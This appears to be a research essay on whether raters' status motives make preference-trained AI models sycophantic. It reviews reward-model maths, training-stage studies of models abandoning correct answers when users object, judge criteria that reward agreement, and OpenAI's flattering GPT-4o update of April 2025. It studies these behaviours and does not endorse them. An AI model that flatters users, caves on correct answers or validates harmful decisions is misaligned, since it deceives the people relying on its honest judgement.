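| HH-RLHF | 0.35 | 38% | 72% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.36 | 38% | 72% |
| Community Alignment | 0.10 | 32% | 41% |

So a preference that looks modest in the data can more than double how often a model agrees, and the small difference between datasets becomes a large one. But if the starting model agreed only 1% of the time, even HH-RLHF's bonus would raise this to just under 6% at $\beta = 5$.

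These figures are only illustrations. The bonus includes warranted agreement and any effect of clarity, leaves out ties, and treats every difference in agreeableness as the same size. The formula also assumes that training reaches its optimum. InstructGPT's penalty weight was 0.02, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 50. With that $\beta$, a constant bonus of 0.35 would make a model agree with practically everything. Real assistants don't, so either training must stop well short of the optimum or other rewards must counteract the bonus.

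Those other rewards make the effect of a bias easy to misread. Suppose correcting a false claim receives a reward of 0.5 for accuracy, while agreeing with it receives the bonus of 0.35. At $\beta = 5$, agreement falls from 30% to 17%. Without the raters' bias, it would have fallen to about 3%. A comparison of the assistant before and after training would show an improvement, even though the bias made false agreement five times as common as it would otherwise have been.

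The same mathematics applies to any other feature that raters like or dislike. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use it for the preferences of raters under strain. It also shows how training can make displays of virtue less common. Raters' dislike of sustainability talk in Community Alignment corresponds to a reward difference of about −0.71. If a model brought up sustainability in 10% of its answers before training, training on this difference would reduce that to about 5% at $\beta = 1$ and 0.3% at $\beta = 5$.

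### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the condition holds in practice by adding a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsing responses scored higher on average.

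Researchers had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, the selected response agreed more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. This supports the theory. An assistant trained with full reinforcement learning also agreed more often than its predecessor.

But on most prompts the reward favoured the correction, so the overall effect of training could be to increase or reduce agreement with users. The 30% to 40% also may not reflect a bias towards agreement. If a reward model's scores were unrelated to correctness or the user's opinion, it would still score the agreeing responses higher on about half of the prompts by chance.

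*One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this problem by looking only at questions a reward model initially judged correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models switched to it in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. On multiple-choice maths problems, one small reward model switched 60% of the time, and a larger one from the same series 25%. If the two learned from similar comparisons, as seems likely, the difference came from the models' abilities rather than the raters' tastes.

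Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that user-raters will produce more sycophantic assistants than third-party raters will. One reason would be that raters like supportive responses. Another is that user-raters who hold the false belief in the prompt will choose the response that repeats it because they think it is true, even if they have no wish for praise or status. An experiment that found more sycophancy with user-raters would still have to separate vanity from honest error.

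### Before and after preference training

If raters were the main source of sycophancy, it should increase sharply when an assistant trains on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this with three tests on three open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when a user disputes it. In the second, users describe themselves and their opinions, and the model chooses between two positions. The third is the ELEPHANT test of warmth and deference in personal advice.

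| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Disputed answers | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Disputed answers | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
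| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Personal advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Personal advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only 4 of the 9 comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of their score after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that preferences matter less than developers' choices of earlier training data.

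The 92% is a little high because not all of each score is sycophancy. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user would score about 50%. Counting only the score above 50%, Tülu 3 had 83% of its later sycophancy before preference training. Changes in the scores also can't reveal a bias that kept preference training from reducing sycophancy further, as in the example where agreement fell to 17% instead of 3%.

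Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly different training examples activated it. Fine-tuning examples and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The highest-scoring datasets were fine-tuning datasets.

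That doesn't mean fine-tuning data had more influence, because preference training works on the difference between a chosen response and a rejected one, and in all three models the chosen responses scored higher. The measure may pick up cheerfulness as well as sycophancy, since the highest-scoring datasets often featured named characters and words such as "glad" and "fun".

### Who supplied the preferences?

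The models studied in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) learned from hardly any human preferences, although the title suggests that such preferences are harmless. According to the paper, OLMo 3's preference data had two main parts. In 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. In another 125,000, the developers labelled a response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, without anyone judging the responses. An AI judge also chose the preferred responses for Tülu 3. SmolLM3's developers reused Tülu 3's preferences and added pairs from the same two Qwen models.

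So the 4 in 9 figure describes what AI-made preferences do to small open models. Human preferences might do more or less.

Human raters' influence could also have entered earlier, through the fine-tuning data. Much of that data consists of responses from leading companies' assistants, which were themselves trained on preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they can't trace the influence because the companies keep their methods private. Suppose raters' preferences made one assistant agreeable, and its answers were then used to fine-tune another. The second model would already be agreeable before its own preference training, so comparing its training stages would miss the raters' influence.

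In the researchers' first check, a collection of human preferences from Reddit scored lower for sycophancy than the fine-tuning data. This is only weak reassurance, because Reddit users were voting on comments that other people had written, often to strangers. Settling the question would require comparing fine-tuning examples that the same company's model wrote before and after it learned from human ratings.

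### Agreement without anyone preferring it

Preference training can make a model sycophantic even when no rater prefers agreement. Blank and colleagues gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model had answered correctly, then had a user tell the models they were wrong. OLMo 3 abandoned its answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

Its preference data contained almost nothing that resembles this situation. Only 4% of the examples had more than one exchange. A search found 11 examples in which the user corrected a fact, and in each, both responses accepted the correction.

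The increase came mainly from the pairs in which the larger Qwen model automatically won. That model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. OLMo 3 gave in 35% of the time when trained on those pairs alone, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed so that the smaller model always won. Across 15 versions trained with different pairs of teachers, the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy explained about three quarters of the variation in the results.

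A model apparently learns to resemble the model that wrote the winning responses, including in ways that the responses don't show. This makes it hard to infer raters' motives from an assistant's behaviour. If raters usually prefer the stronger model because it gives better answers, and stronger models happen to be more agreeable, an assistant could become agreeable even though its raters cared only about quality.

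The size of the effect depends a lot on the test. Yang and colleagues also disputed OLMo 3's answers and found an increase of only 3.3 points from the same stage of training. Their users pushed much harder, with escalating objections that ended in citations, and the model was already giving in about 60% of the time. Blank and colleagues averaged over milder and stronger objections and asked every model the same questions, which makes their comparison between stages cleaner. But in Tülu 3, both groups found that preference training slightly reduced the behaviour.

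### Two habits called sycophancy

Some of the disagreement about where sycophancy starts comes from treating two behaviours as one. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models for both. In one test, they put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a question. In the other, the model answered first and the user then objected.

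They also separated how far a suggestion moves a model from how sure the model was to begin with. A suggestion that moves the model by 1.5 on the log-odds scale changes its answer if the right answer led by 1, but not if it led by 2. Training after the base stage made these leads 2 to 20 times larger, so a model can change its answer less often even if suggestions move it just as far. This might help explain why the scores for disputed answers fell after fine-tuning in Yang's results.

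All the base models already moved towards an answer the user suggested, and moved further for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. This is hardly flattery, since simply mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half as much effect as a professor's endorsement.

The results were different when a user objected by saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models mostly kept their answers, but the released models abandoned more than half of the answers they had been least sure of. This tendency to give in appeared during supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta did train with human preferences, gave up nearly all of its least certain answers, but Meta hasn't released the intermediate versions that would show when this tendency appeared.

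In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 open models through 741 saved versions. They used moral questions, such as whether it was wrong to put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves so that every version had the same position to defend, then had the user disagree.

Most of the models gave in before any training as assistants, and later training changed the average by a median of 11 percentage points, up in some models and down in others. In OLMo 3, the behaviour increased sharply late in pretraining, when its developers added examples of instructions and answers. A base model may therefore have already been trained on a lot of assistant-style text, so its sycophancy may not come from ordinary human writing.

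A model's average score can also barely move during preference training even though the model comes to give in more on some questions and less on others. In six models that Huang and Cai compared closely, the base version predicted almost none of the pattern of questions the model gave in on, while the version straight after preference training predicted 85% to 98% of what remained after they accounted for how the model answered without pressure. If raters wanted flattery only about certain things, such as their own character, a test that averages over maths and medicine would probably miss it.

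### When AI judges apply admirable values

Companies can also introduce a bias through the instructions they give AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one set of marking criteria that emphasised it and one that emphasised its opposite. An AI judge then used the criteria to reward a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

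Some of the criteria came close to requiring sycophancy, although nobody had asked for it. The social harmony criteria rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and the supportiveness criteria penalised responses that challenged the user's position.

For all 20 values, the model trained on the value agreed inappropriately more often than the model trained on its opposite. The averages were 39.9% and 36.9%, compared with 37.9% for a model whose judge promoted no particular value. The gap between the two groups grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, and was still growing when training stopped. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6 points.

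The researchers had searched for values likely to cause this problem. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that the problem can occur, but doesn't estimate how often.

It also suggests a link between flattery and displays of virtue that the datasets of human choices don't reveal. A company that wants its assistant to seem kind may write criteria that reward kindness, and a judge may apply them by rewarding agreement. The concern for appearances would then come from the company rather than the raters.

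### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user ratings apparently affecting an assistant is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

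The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and probably amplified the problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

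This is the closest thing to a real-world test of the theory. Users who click thumbs-up are acting as raters, and they often have a personal stake in the answer. Adding their ratings to the reward appears to have made the assistant more flattering, as the mean-gap condition would predict if users preferred agreement.

But OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. It called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't publish a comparison with and without the new reward or say where the main reward signal came from. If that signal relied on paid raters, their ratings had been restraining the flattery that another group's ratings encouraged.

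The clicks also don't show whether users wanted status, comfort or simply a pleasant answer.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the model. The testers had much less at stake in the conversations than ordinary users did, which may have made the flattery easier for them to notice.

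## Are preferences shaped by status a distortion or part of what people value?

Calling a rating distorted implies that it should have matched some standard, such as the truth, the company's wishes or what the rater really values. A status motive can move a rating away from one of these standards and closer to another, so whether it distorts the rating depends on which standard is used.

Two imaginary cases illustrate the disagreement. In the holiday case, a rater compares two answers to somebody planning a week in Portugal. One lists the cheapest flight and hotel. The other suggests taking the train and staying in a solar-powered guesthouse, which costs 50% more. The rater praises the sustainable holiday and picks that answer, but later books the cheap one for themselves. In the quarrel case, a user describes an argument with a colleague, compares the responses, and picks the one that says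 the user was right. The holiday case is harder to judge, though it may be rare, since Community Alignment's annotators mostly marked down talk of sustainability.

### What the ratings are for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to consider, give evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Companies seldom say which role they have in mind.

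If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement, a good rating is the one the designers would have given. Ouyang and colleagues said they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as researchers. A wish for status could even help here, because a rater who wants to impress the designers has a reason to work out what they want. The same wish makes ratings worse if the rater is trying to impress someone else or misjudges the designers, perhaps by assuming they admire moral language that they find tiresome.

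A status motive is more harmful when raters are supposed to give evidence about facts. Suppose two responses disagree about a factual question, and one of them matches what the rater already believes. This agreeable response is equally likely to be right or wrong. If 30% of raters always pick it, and the rest judge on the merits and pick the correct response 80% of the time, it gets 86% of the votes when it is correct and 44% when it is wrong. A vote for it is then only about twice as likely when it is correct as when it is wrong, compared with four times as likely if all raters judged on the merits. A vote against it is still four times as likely when it is wrong, so anyone who knew about the bias would need to discount only the votes for the agreeable response.

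More raters usually means better evidence, and with these numbers a large enough group would still get the right answer by majority vote. But if more than 37.5% of raters always chose the agreeable response, it would tend to win the majority even when it was wrong, and adding raters would make that mistake more likely.

Raters can also give evidence about what a community thinks, for example whether people find a song lyric offensive. Someone who wants to be admired may be good at this, because they pay attention to what other people admire. But the same motive can mislead a company that treats raters as a sample of the community and infers the community's opinions from their own. Most people might privately find a word harmless, believe that everyone else minds it, and call it offensive to look considerate. The ratings would then describe a standard that hardly anybody privately holds, although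 a rule that everyone enforces in public is arguably still a community standard.

If raters have a right to decide how an assistant behaves, their motives don't obviously cancel that right, just as a ballot still counts if the voter cast it to feel virtuous. Coyne argues, however, that a lone rater has no such authority, though a group can have it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agrees to respect their decisions. Contractors whom a company picked for agreeing with its researchers don't qualify, and neither do the self-selected visitors to Arena.

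Coyne recommends choosing the role to suit the question. Designers could decide on an assistant's tone, raters could give evidence about medical doses, and representatives could settle whether it should take sides in political controversies. The paper leaves open whether using the wrong role contributes to sycophancy. It plausibly could, because a rater asked only which response is "better" may pick the one they like more over the more accurate one.

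### The case for the public answer

The rater's own values are another possible standard, but the holiday rater seems to have two sets of them. One argument for trusting their public answer draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to want it, so taking it doesn't prove that they value it more than being free of it. Similarly, the rater who booked the cheap holiday may still care about the environment and wish that this concern had more influence on what they do.

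Frankfurt also distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to move you to act. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of online teaching notes, retells his example of a psychologist who wants to feel a craving for a drug, in order to understand patients better, but does not want to take it. A rater who enjoys the thought of being someone who cares about emissions resembles the psychologist, while one who wants that concern to decide their bookings resembles an addict trying to quit. The second rater has a much stronger claim that the rating expresses their better judgement. Both would pick the train, but one way to tell them apart is to ask whether they would be glad or annoyed if their travel site started showing trains first.

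The political theorist Jon Elster made a different argument for public answers, which he called the civilising force of hypocrisy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that an audience makes it embarrassing for politicians to give selfish reasons, so they give principled ones. They then look opportunistic if they abandon a principle when it stops suiting them, and over time they may come to believe in principles they at first only pretended to hold.

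*The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) also explains why private choice can be a poor model for public choice. Shoppers can please themselves because their choices mostly affect only them, but citizens also choose for other people, who can reasonably object to a decision based on spite or prejudice. A rater training a personal assistant that nobody else will use is close to a shopper, whereas a contractor whose choices help train a model with millions of users is closer to a citizen. John Stuart Mill favoured open voting for a similar reason. He believed that voters owe it to everyone else to consider the public interest, and would do so more carefully if others could see and criticise their votes.

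The evidence for the civilising effect is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by Nina Eliasoph, who found that activists talked about justice and the common good in private but gave more self-interested reasons in public. Daniel Naurin found a similar pattern among industry lobbyists in the European Union. The activists and lobbyists had different audiences from a politician's, and perhaps those audiences expected them to stick up for their own side.

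The second step of Elster's argument also depends on an audience that remembers. A politician who praises fairness has to face the same journalists again, but a rater rarely has to explain to the same person how one choice fits with another. An audience might therefore lead raters to make nobler choices without improving their values.

Some audiences also don't want what is good for the public. Jeremy Bentham favoured secret ballots when open voting would expose voters to pressure from people whose interests conflicted with the public's. Paid raters answer to a company that profits when people enjoy using its assistant, so a rating that pleases the company may differ from the one a fair-minded citizen would give.

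### The case for private behaviour

If Simler and Hanson are right that people often give noble reasons for behaviour that serves their status, professed ideals are an unreliable guide to what people want. Raters can also pick the train in a rating task without having to pay for a ticket. An assistant trained on such choices might serve nobody. Suppose ten raters all think the cheap holiday is better, for themselves and for others, but each picks the sustainable one because the other raters are watching. The assistant then learns a preference that none of them has. Elster describes the same danger in voting, where people who misreport their preferences can produce a result that everybody likes less than some alternative.

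This is a strong objection to taking ratings at face value, but private behaviour can mislead too. The holiday rater may have booked the cheap hotel because they couldn't afford the other one. A smoker who has tried and failed to quit five times buys a lot of cigarettes, but the attempts are probably better evidence of what that smoker values than the purchases are.

The rater may not even be inconsistent. One person's holiday makes almost no difference to the climate, but advice that reaches millions of travellers might. Similarly, many people would avoid paying for a new road if they could, yet would vote for a tax that made everyone pay. Someone can sensibly want assistants to steer people towards trains and still see little point in being the only one to pay extra.

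The suspicion that status has distorted a rating is more convincing if the rater dislikes the same advice when an assistant gives it to them. Someone who rewards green travel suggestions at work but skips them when planning their own trip, even though they could afford to follow them, probably doesn't want an assistant that makes such suggestions. They might still sincerely think the suggestions do other people good.

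### Screening preferences before counting them

Some philosophers and economists argue that even real preferences should not always count. Their arguments are about how to combine what different people want when making laws and public policy, and training a reward model involves much the same task.

The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, thought that what is good for people depends on their own preferences. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, he distinguishes "manifest" preferences, which show in what people do, from "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a suitable state of mind. He argues that only true preferences should count. Suppose someone prefers a response that praises their business plan because they believe the praise. If they knew the plan would bankrupt them, they would want a warning instead,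 so their preference for the flattering response is not a true one.

Harsanyi also excludes true preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argues that morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another. Whether this rules out a wish for status depends on the kind of status. Elster suggests that it may be unethical to want things that only a few people can have, such as twice the average income, partly because one way to get ahead is to hold others back. Wanting to seem better than other raters is a wish of this sort, but wanting to feel like a decent person is not, since it takes nothing from anyone else.

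The weakness of Harsanyi's approach is that somebody has to decide which preferences count. Harsanyi admits that a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be "a major step forward", so he didn't have one. A company that claimed to know what its users would truly want could use his approach to justify almost any assistant.

Ronald Dworkin would instead draw the line between personal preferences, about what you get yourself, and external preferences, about what other people get, as Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. A white applicant might support a segregated law school because it improves their own chances or because they despise Black people. Dworkin would ignore the second preference because it is external. He argued that counting it is a form of double counting, since how well Black applicants do would then depend on other people's respect for them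 as well as on competition for places.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences is *under*counting, because it gives less weight to the people who hold them. Chang also objects that Dworkin would disregard even a preference about your own life if it came from your moral views. A planner who followed Dworkin would therefore ignore the satisfaction that environmentalists get from recycling and might try to make them recycle less. Chang proposes counting moral preferences about how to live your own life and leaving out those about how other people should live theirs.

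These proposals give opposite results when applied to ratings. Harsanyi's test removes the taste for false praise but may keep a considered belief that people should travel by train. Dworkin's test removes that belief, at least when it concerns someone else's holiday, but keeps the taste for praise, because wanting to hear that you are right is a preference about how others treat you. Dworkin's test would still count the interests of people harmed by climate change, since their wish to keep their homes dry is a personal preference.

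Robert Goodin offers a third way to screen preferences in *Laundering preferences*, an essay first published in 1986. He distinguishes filtering the preferences that go into a collective decision from filtering the decisions that come out. Rights mostly filter the output, by forbidding certain decisions however many people want them. Goodin prefers to filter the input and to justify doing so by people's own preferences. For instance, if a person wishes they didn't have some desire, leaving it out respects what they want.

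Goodin acknowledges an objection to this. If preferences differ only in strength, it isn't clear why a faint wish to be a better person should outweigh a strong wish for a cheap hotel. He answers by appealing to people's self-image and self-respect, but concern for self-image is what might have skewed the rating. Elster mentions a more practical worry, that powerful people would misuse any method of removing undesirable preferences. A company that decided which ratings were "just status" could easily discard the ones it found inconvenient.

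### Why flattery and virtue may deserve different verdicts

If the rater who quarrelled with a colleague was in the wrong, their preference does poorly by most of these standards. Their choice is poor evidence about who was right. They probably wouldn't make the same choice if they knew how the colleague saw the quarrel, and few people would want an adviser who took their side whatever they had done.

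Seeking praise can also make the praise worthless. Goodin borrows Hegel's example of a master who wants recognition from a slave but treats the slave as a thing, which makes the recognition worthless. Elster compared this to a country that gets diplomatic recognition from one of its own colonies. Similarly, people who like being told they are right generally want to hear it from someone who might have disagreed, and an assistant that has learned to agree every time can't give them that.

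People sometimes enjoy praise they know is empty, as the players in Fogg and Nass's guessing game did. If someone asks for encouragement an hour before a job interview, understands that this is what they are getting, and is glad of it afterwards, their preference is not a distortion. Flattery is most clearly a distortion when it works only because the person mistakes it for an honest opinion.

A preference for displaying virtue doesn't undermine itself in this way. If an assistant persuades travellers to take the train, emissions fall by the same amount whether the raters who trained it to do so cared about the climate or about their image. The display can also match what raters value on reflection. In that case, treating it as an error would train the assistant on the moments when raters fall short of their own values.

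The better objection to the holiday rater's choice is that the rater was choosing for someone else. The user, who may have saved all year for the trip they wanted help planning, gets a more expensive suggestion or a little guilt so that the rater can feel principled. Flattery usually misleads the same person who enjoys it, whereas a third-party rater who rewards virtue can leave a stranger to bear the consequences. But this objection has little to do with status, because it would apply equally to a sincere environmentalist who made the same choice.

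## How could status signalling in ratings be measured and reduced?

The most direct test would randomly assign people to rate chatbot responses either in public or in private. Nobody appears to have published such a test, but an experiment on a related kind of annotation shows it could be done.

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers with annotation experience to categorise images. Workers gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then switch. An HR specialist would later review anonymised profiles and help decide which 30% of workers to invite back at double the pay. In the control group, the specialist saw only each worker's accuracy. For everyone else, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.

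Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when switching was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Their final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% when it was visible, even though they knew the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be next time. So annotators change their answers when others can see them, and will do less accurate work to make a better impression.

This audience influenced their future pay, so they may have cared more about getting the job than about being admired. But *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), a companion study, found a similar drop in AI use and performance when other people's opinions had no effect on pay.

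The workers seem to have wanted to look confident in their own judgement. When they learned that public feedback on their profile would mention their use of AI, the share who asked for the feedback to praise their confidence more than doubled. The same desire to look confident could lead raters to reject flattering responses in public.

Evidence from social media gives less support to the status explanation. In June 2024, X (formerly Twitter) began letting only a post's author see who had liked it. In *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) compared likes for accounts that people might be embarrassed to endorse, such as extremists and OnlyFans performers, with likes for actors, gamers and singers. Across 153,704 posts, the change raised likes for the potentially embarrassing accounts by an estimated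 1%, with a margin of error from a 2.3% fall to a 4.4% rise.

In a survey, 203 X users said they would be about 3 to 5 points more willing, on a 100-point scale, to like posts on topics such as abortion and gun control if their likes were private. Each person answered for both public and private likes, so they could easily guess what the researchers expected. Nearly half said they first learned from the survey that X had made likes private, so many users may have kept behaving as if everyone could see their likes. An experiment on raters would need to tell them who can see their choices and check that they believe it.

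### The missing experiment

A good experiment would vary both the audience and who wrote the prompt. Each participant could write a few prompts that matter to them, such as a request for feedback on a story or advice about a quarrel. A language model would draft an answer to each and then rewrite it twice. Both versions would give the same advice, but only one would add praise or a moral remark. A separate panel would check that the two versions were equally useful.

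The person who wrote the prompt and a stranger would then each choose between the two versions. Because both judge the same pair, a difference between their choices can't come from the responses. A random half of the prompt writers and a random half of the strangers would rate in public.

In the public condition, other participants would see each rater's name and choices before meeting the rater for a short discussion. These participants would have no say over pay, which would be the same for everyone. In the private condition, the software would store choices without names. Another group could rate for an audience known to value bluntness, which should reverse the effect if raters are trying to impress people.

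Raters who realise that the study is about flattery may avoid choosing flattering responses. Mixing in pairs that differ in length, layout or humour would help hide the study's purpose. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes a similar advantage in surveys that ask people to judge varied fictional cases instead of asking about their attitudes directly.

How many comparisons would this take? Suppose the flattering version wins 50% of the time in private and 55% in public. The number needed in each group is

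$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two win rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of this size. The result is 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 comparisons per group.

That assumes every comparison is independent, but choices by the same rater tend to be similar. If each rater makes $m$ comparisons and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 comparisons per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 3,050 comparisons from 153 raters.

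Testing whether an audience matters more to authors than to strangers is harder, because it requires comparing two differences. Detecting a 5-point gap between those differences would require twice as many raters in each of the four groups, or about 1,220 in total. PRISM recruited 1,500 people, so an experiment of this size is realistic.

If public and private ratings turned out the same, that would count against signalling to other people but not against self-signalling.

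### Hiding the answer

Survey researchers have ways to ask about things people prefer not to admit, and some would work on ratings.

In a list experiment, people say how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones. Half the raters could see four ordinary pairs of responses and report how many times they preferred the one on the left. The other half would see the same four pairs plus a fifth, which has a flattering response on the left. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.6, about 50% of raters prefer the flattering response. If 60% choose it when their individual choices are recorded, the extra 10 points suggest that some raters choose it to impress others.

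The ordinary pairs add a lot of noise. If raters split about evenly on each, detecting a shift from 50% to 55% would take about 28,000 raters per group, each giving one count. A company also couldn't train on the answers in the usual way, because it wouldn't know which response each rater chose. The exception is a rater who reports five out of five, which reveals all of their choices, including the one the count was meant to hide.

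Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, hides each answer behind chance. In one version, a rater secretly rolls a die before each comparison. On a 1 they must pick the left-hand response, on a 6 the right-hand one, and otherwise whichever they prefer. If a share $p$ of raters prefer the flattering response, and it is on the left, the share who pick it should be

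$$\frac{1}{6} + \frac{2}{3}\,p$$

If 55% pick it, $p$ is 57.5%. This method would need about 3,500 comparisons per group, far fewer than the list experiment. It also labels every comparison, and a reward model could learn from those labels if its formula accounted for the die.

The weakness is that raters may disobey the die. Someone who rolls a 6 has to pick the blunt response and may worry about looking unkind, even though the die gives them an excuse. If one in ten raters who rolled a 6 picked the flattering response instead, the estimate of $p$ would rise by 2.5 points, half the size of the effect the experiment is meant to detect.

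Both methods hide a rater's choice from other people but not from the rater. They can't detect a status motive that raters don't notice in themselves or one that concerns only their self-image.

### Asking about other people

Another approach is to ask raters which response most people would choose, on the theory that they will project their own views onto others and feel free to be frank about them. In *Social Desirability Bias and the Validity of Indirect Questioning* (1993), Robert Fisher found that this kind of indirect question reduced socially desirable answers on sensitive subjects but made no significant difference on neutral ones.

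Indirect questions are easy to add, since raters only have to answer twice, once for themselves and once for how they expect other people to choose. If 60% of raters choose the response with the moral remark for themselves but expect only 45% of other people to choose it, the gap might come from status signalling or from a sincere belief that other people have different preferences.

For *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 annotators whether a moderator should treat two similar comments about different social groups the same way, and then what the average American would say. The share of annotators' own answers that matched their guesses ranged from 73% among LGBTQ+ annotators to 90% among those over 67. The lower figure is not evidence that LGBTQ+ annotators were hiding their opinions, because they have good reason to think that many Americans disagree with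 them about such comments.

A company could also measure each rater's general tendency to give respectable answers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes several questionnaires for this, including the Marlowe-Crowne scale, which has statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". People who claim many such virtues are probably exaggerating. The questionnaire takes only a few minutes. However, unusually conscientious people will also score high, and they may sincerely prefer conscientious responses.

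### Paying for honesty

A company can't simply pay raters for honest preferences, because it has no way to check them. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way around this. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people collectively predicted. The score for an answer is roughly

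$$\ln\frac{\text{actual share who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

and people earn a separate score for accurate predictions.

This works because people treat their own tastes as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose raters think that either 50% or 30% of people prefer a blunt response to a warm one, and consider the two figures equally likely. A rater who prefers the blunt response will give the higher figure a probability of 62.5% and predict that 42.5% of people share that preference. A rater who prefers the warm response will predict that 38.3% of people prefer the blunt one.

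If 50% of raters truly prefer the blunt response, the average prediction will be about 40.4%, so choosing that response scores ln(0.50/0.404), or 0.21. If 30% truly prefer it, the average prediction will be about 39.6%, and the same choice scores −0.28. A rater who prefers the blunt response therefore has an expected score of about 0.03 for answering honestly and −0.05 for claiming to prefer the warm one. In this example, raters who prefer the warm response can also expect a higher score if they answer honestly.

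The method has done well in tests. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, when a third of the items didn't exist. Paying people according to their scores made them more truthful. This is encouraging for ratings, because people may pretend to know scientific terms to seem clever. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) also found that the method made answers more honest in large online surveys where the researchers knew what honest answers should look like on average.

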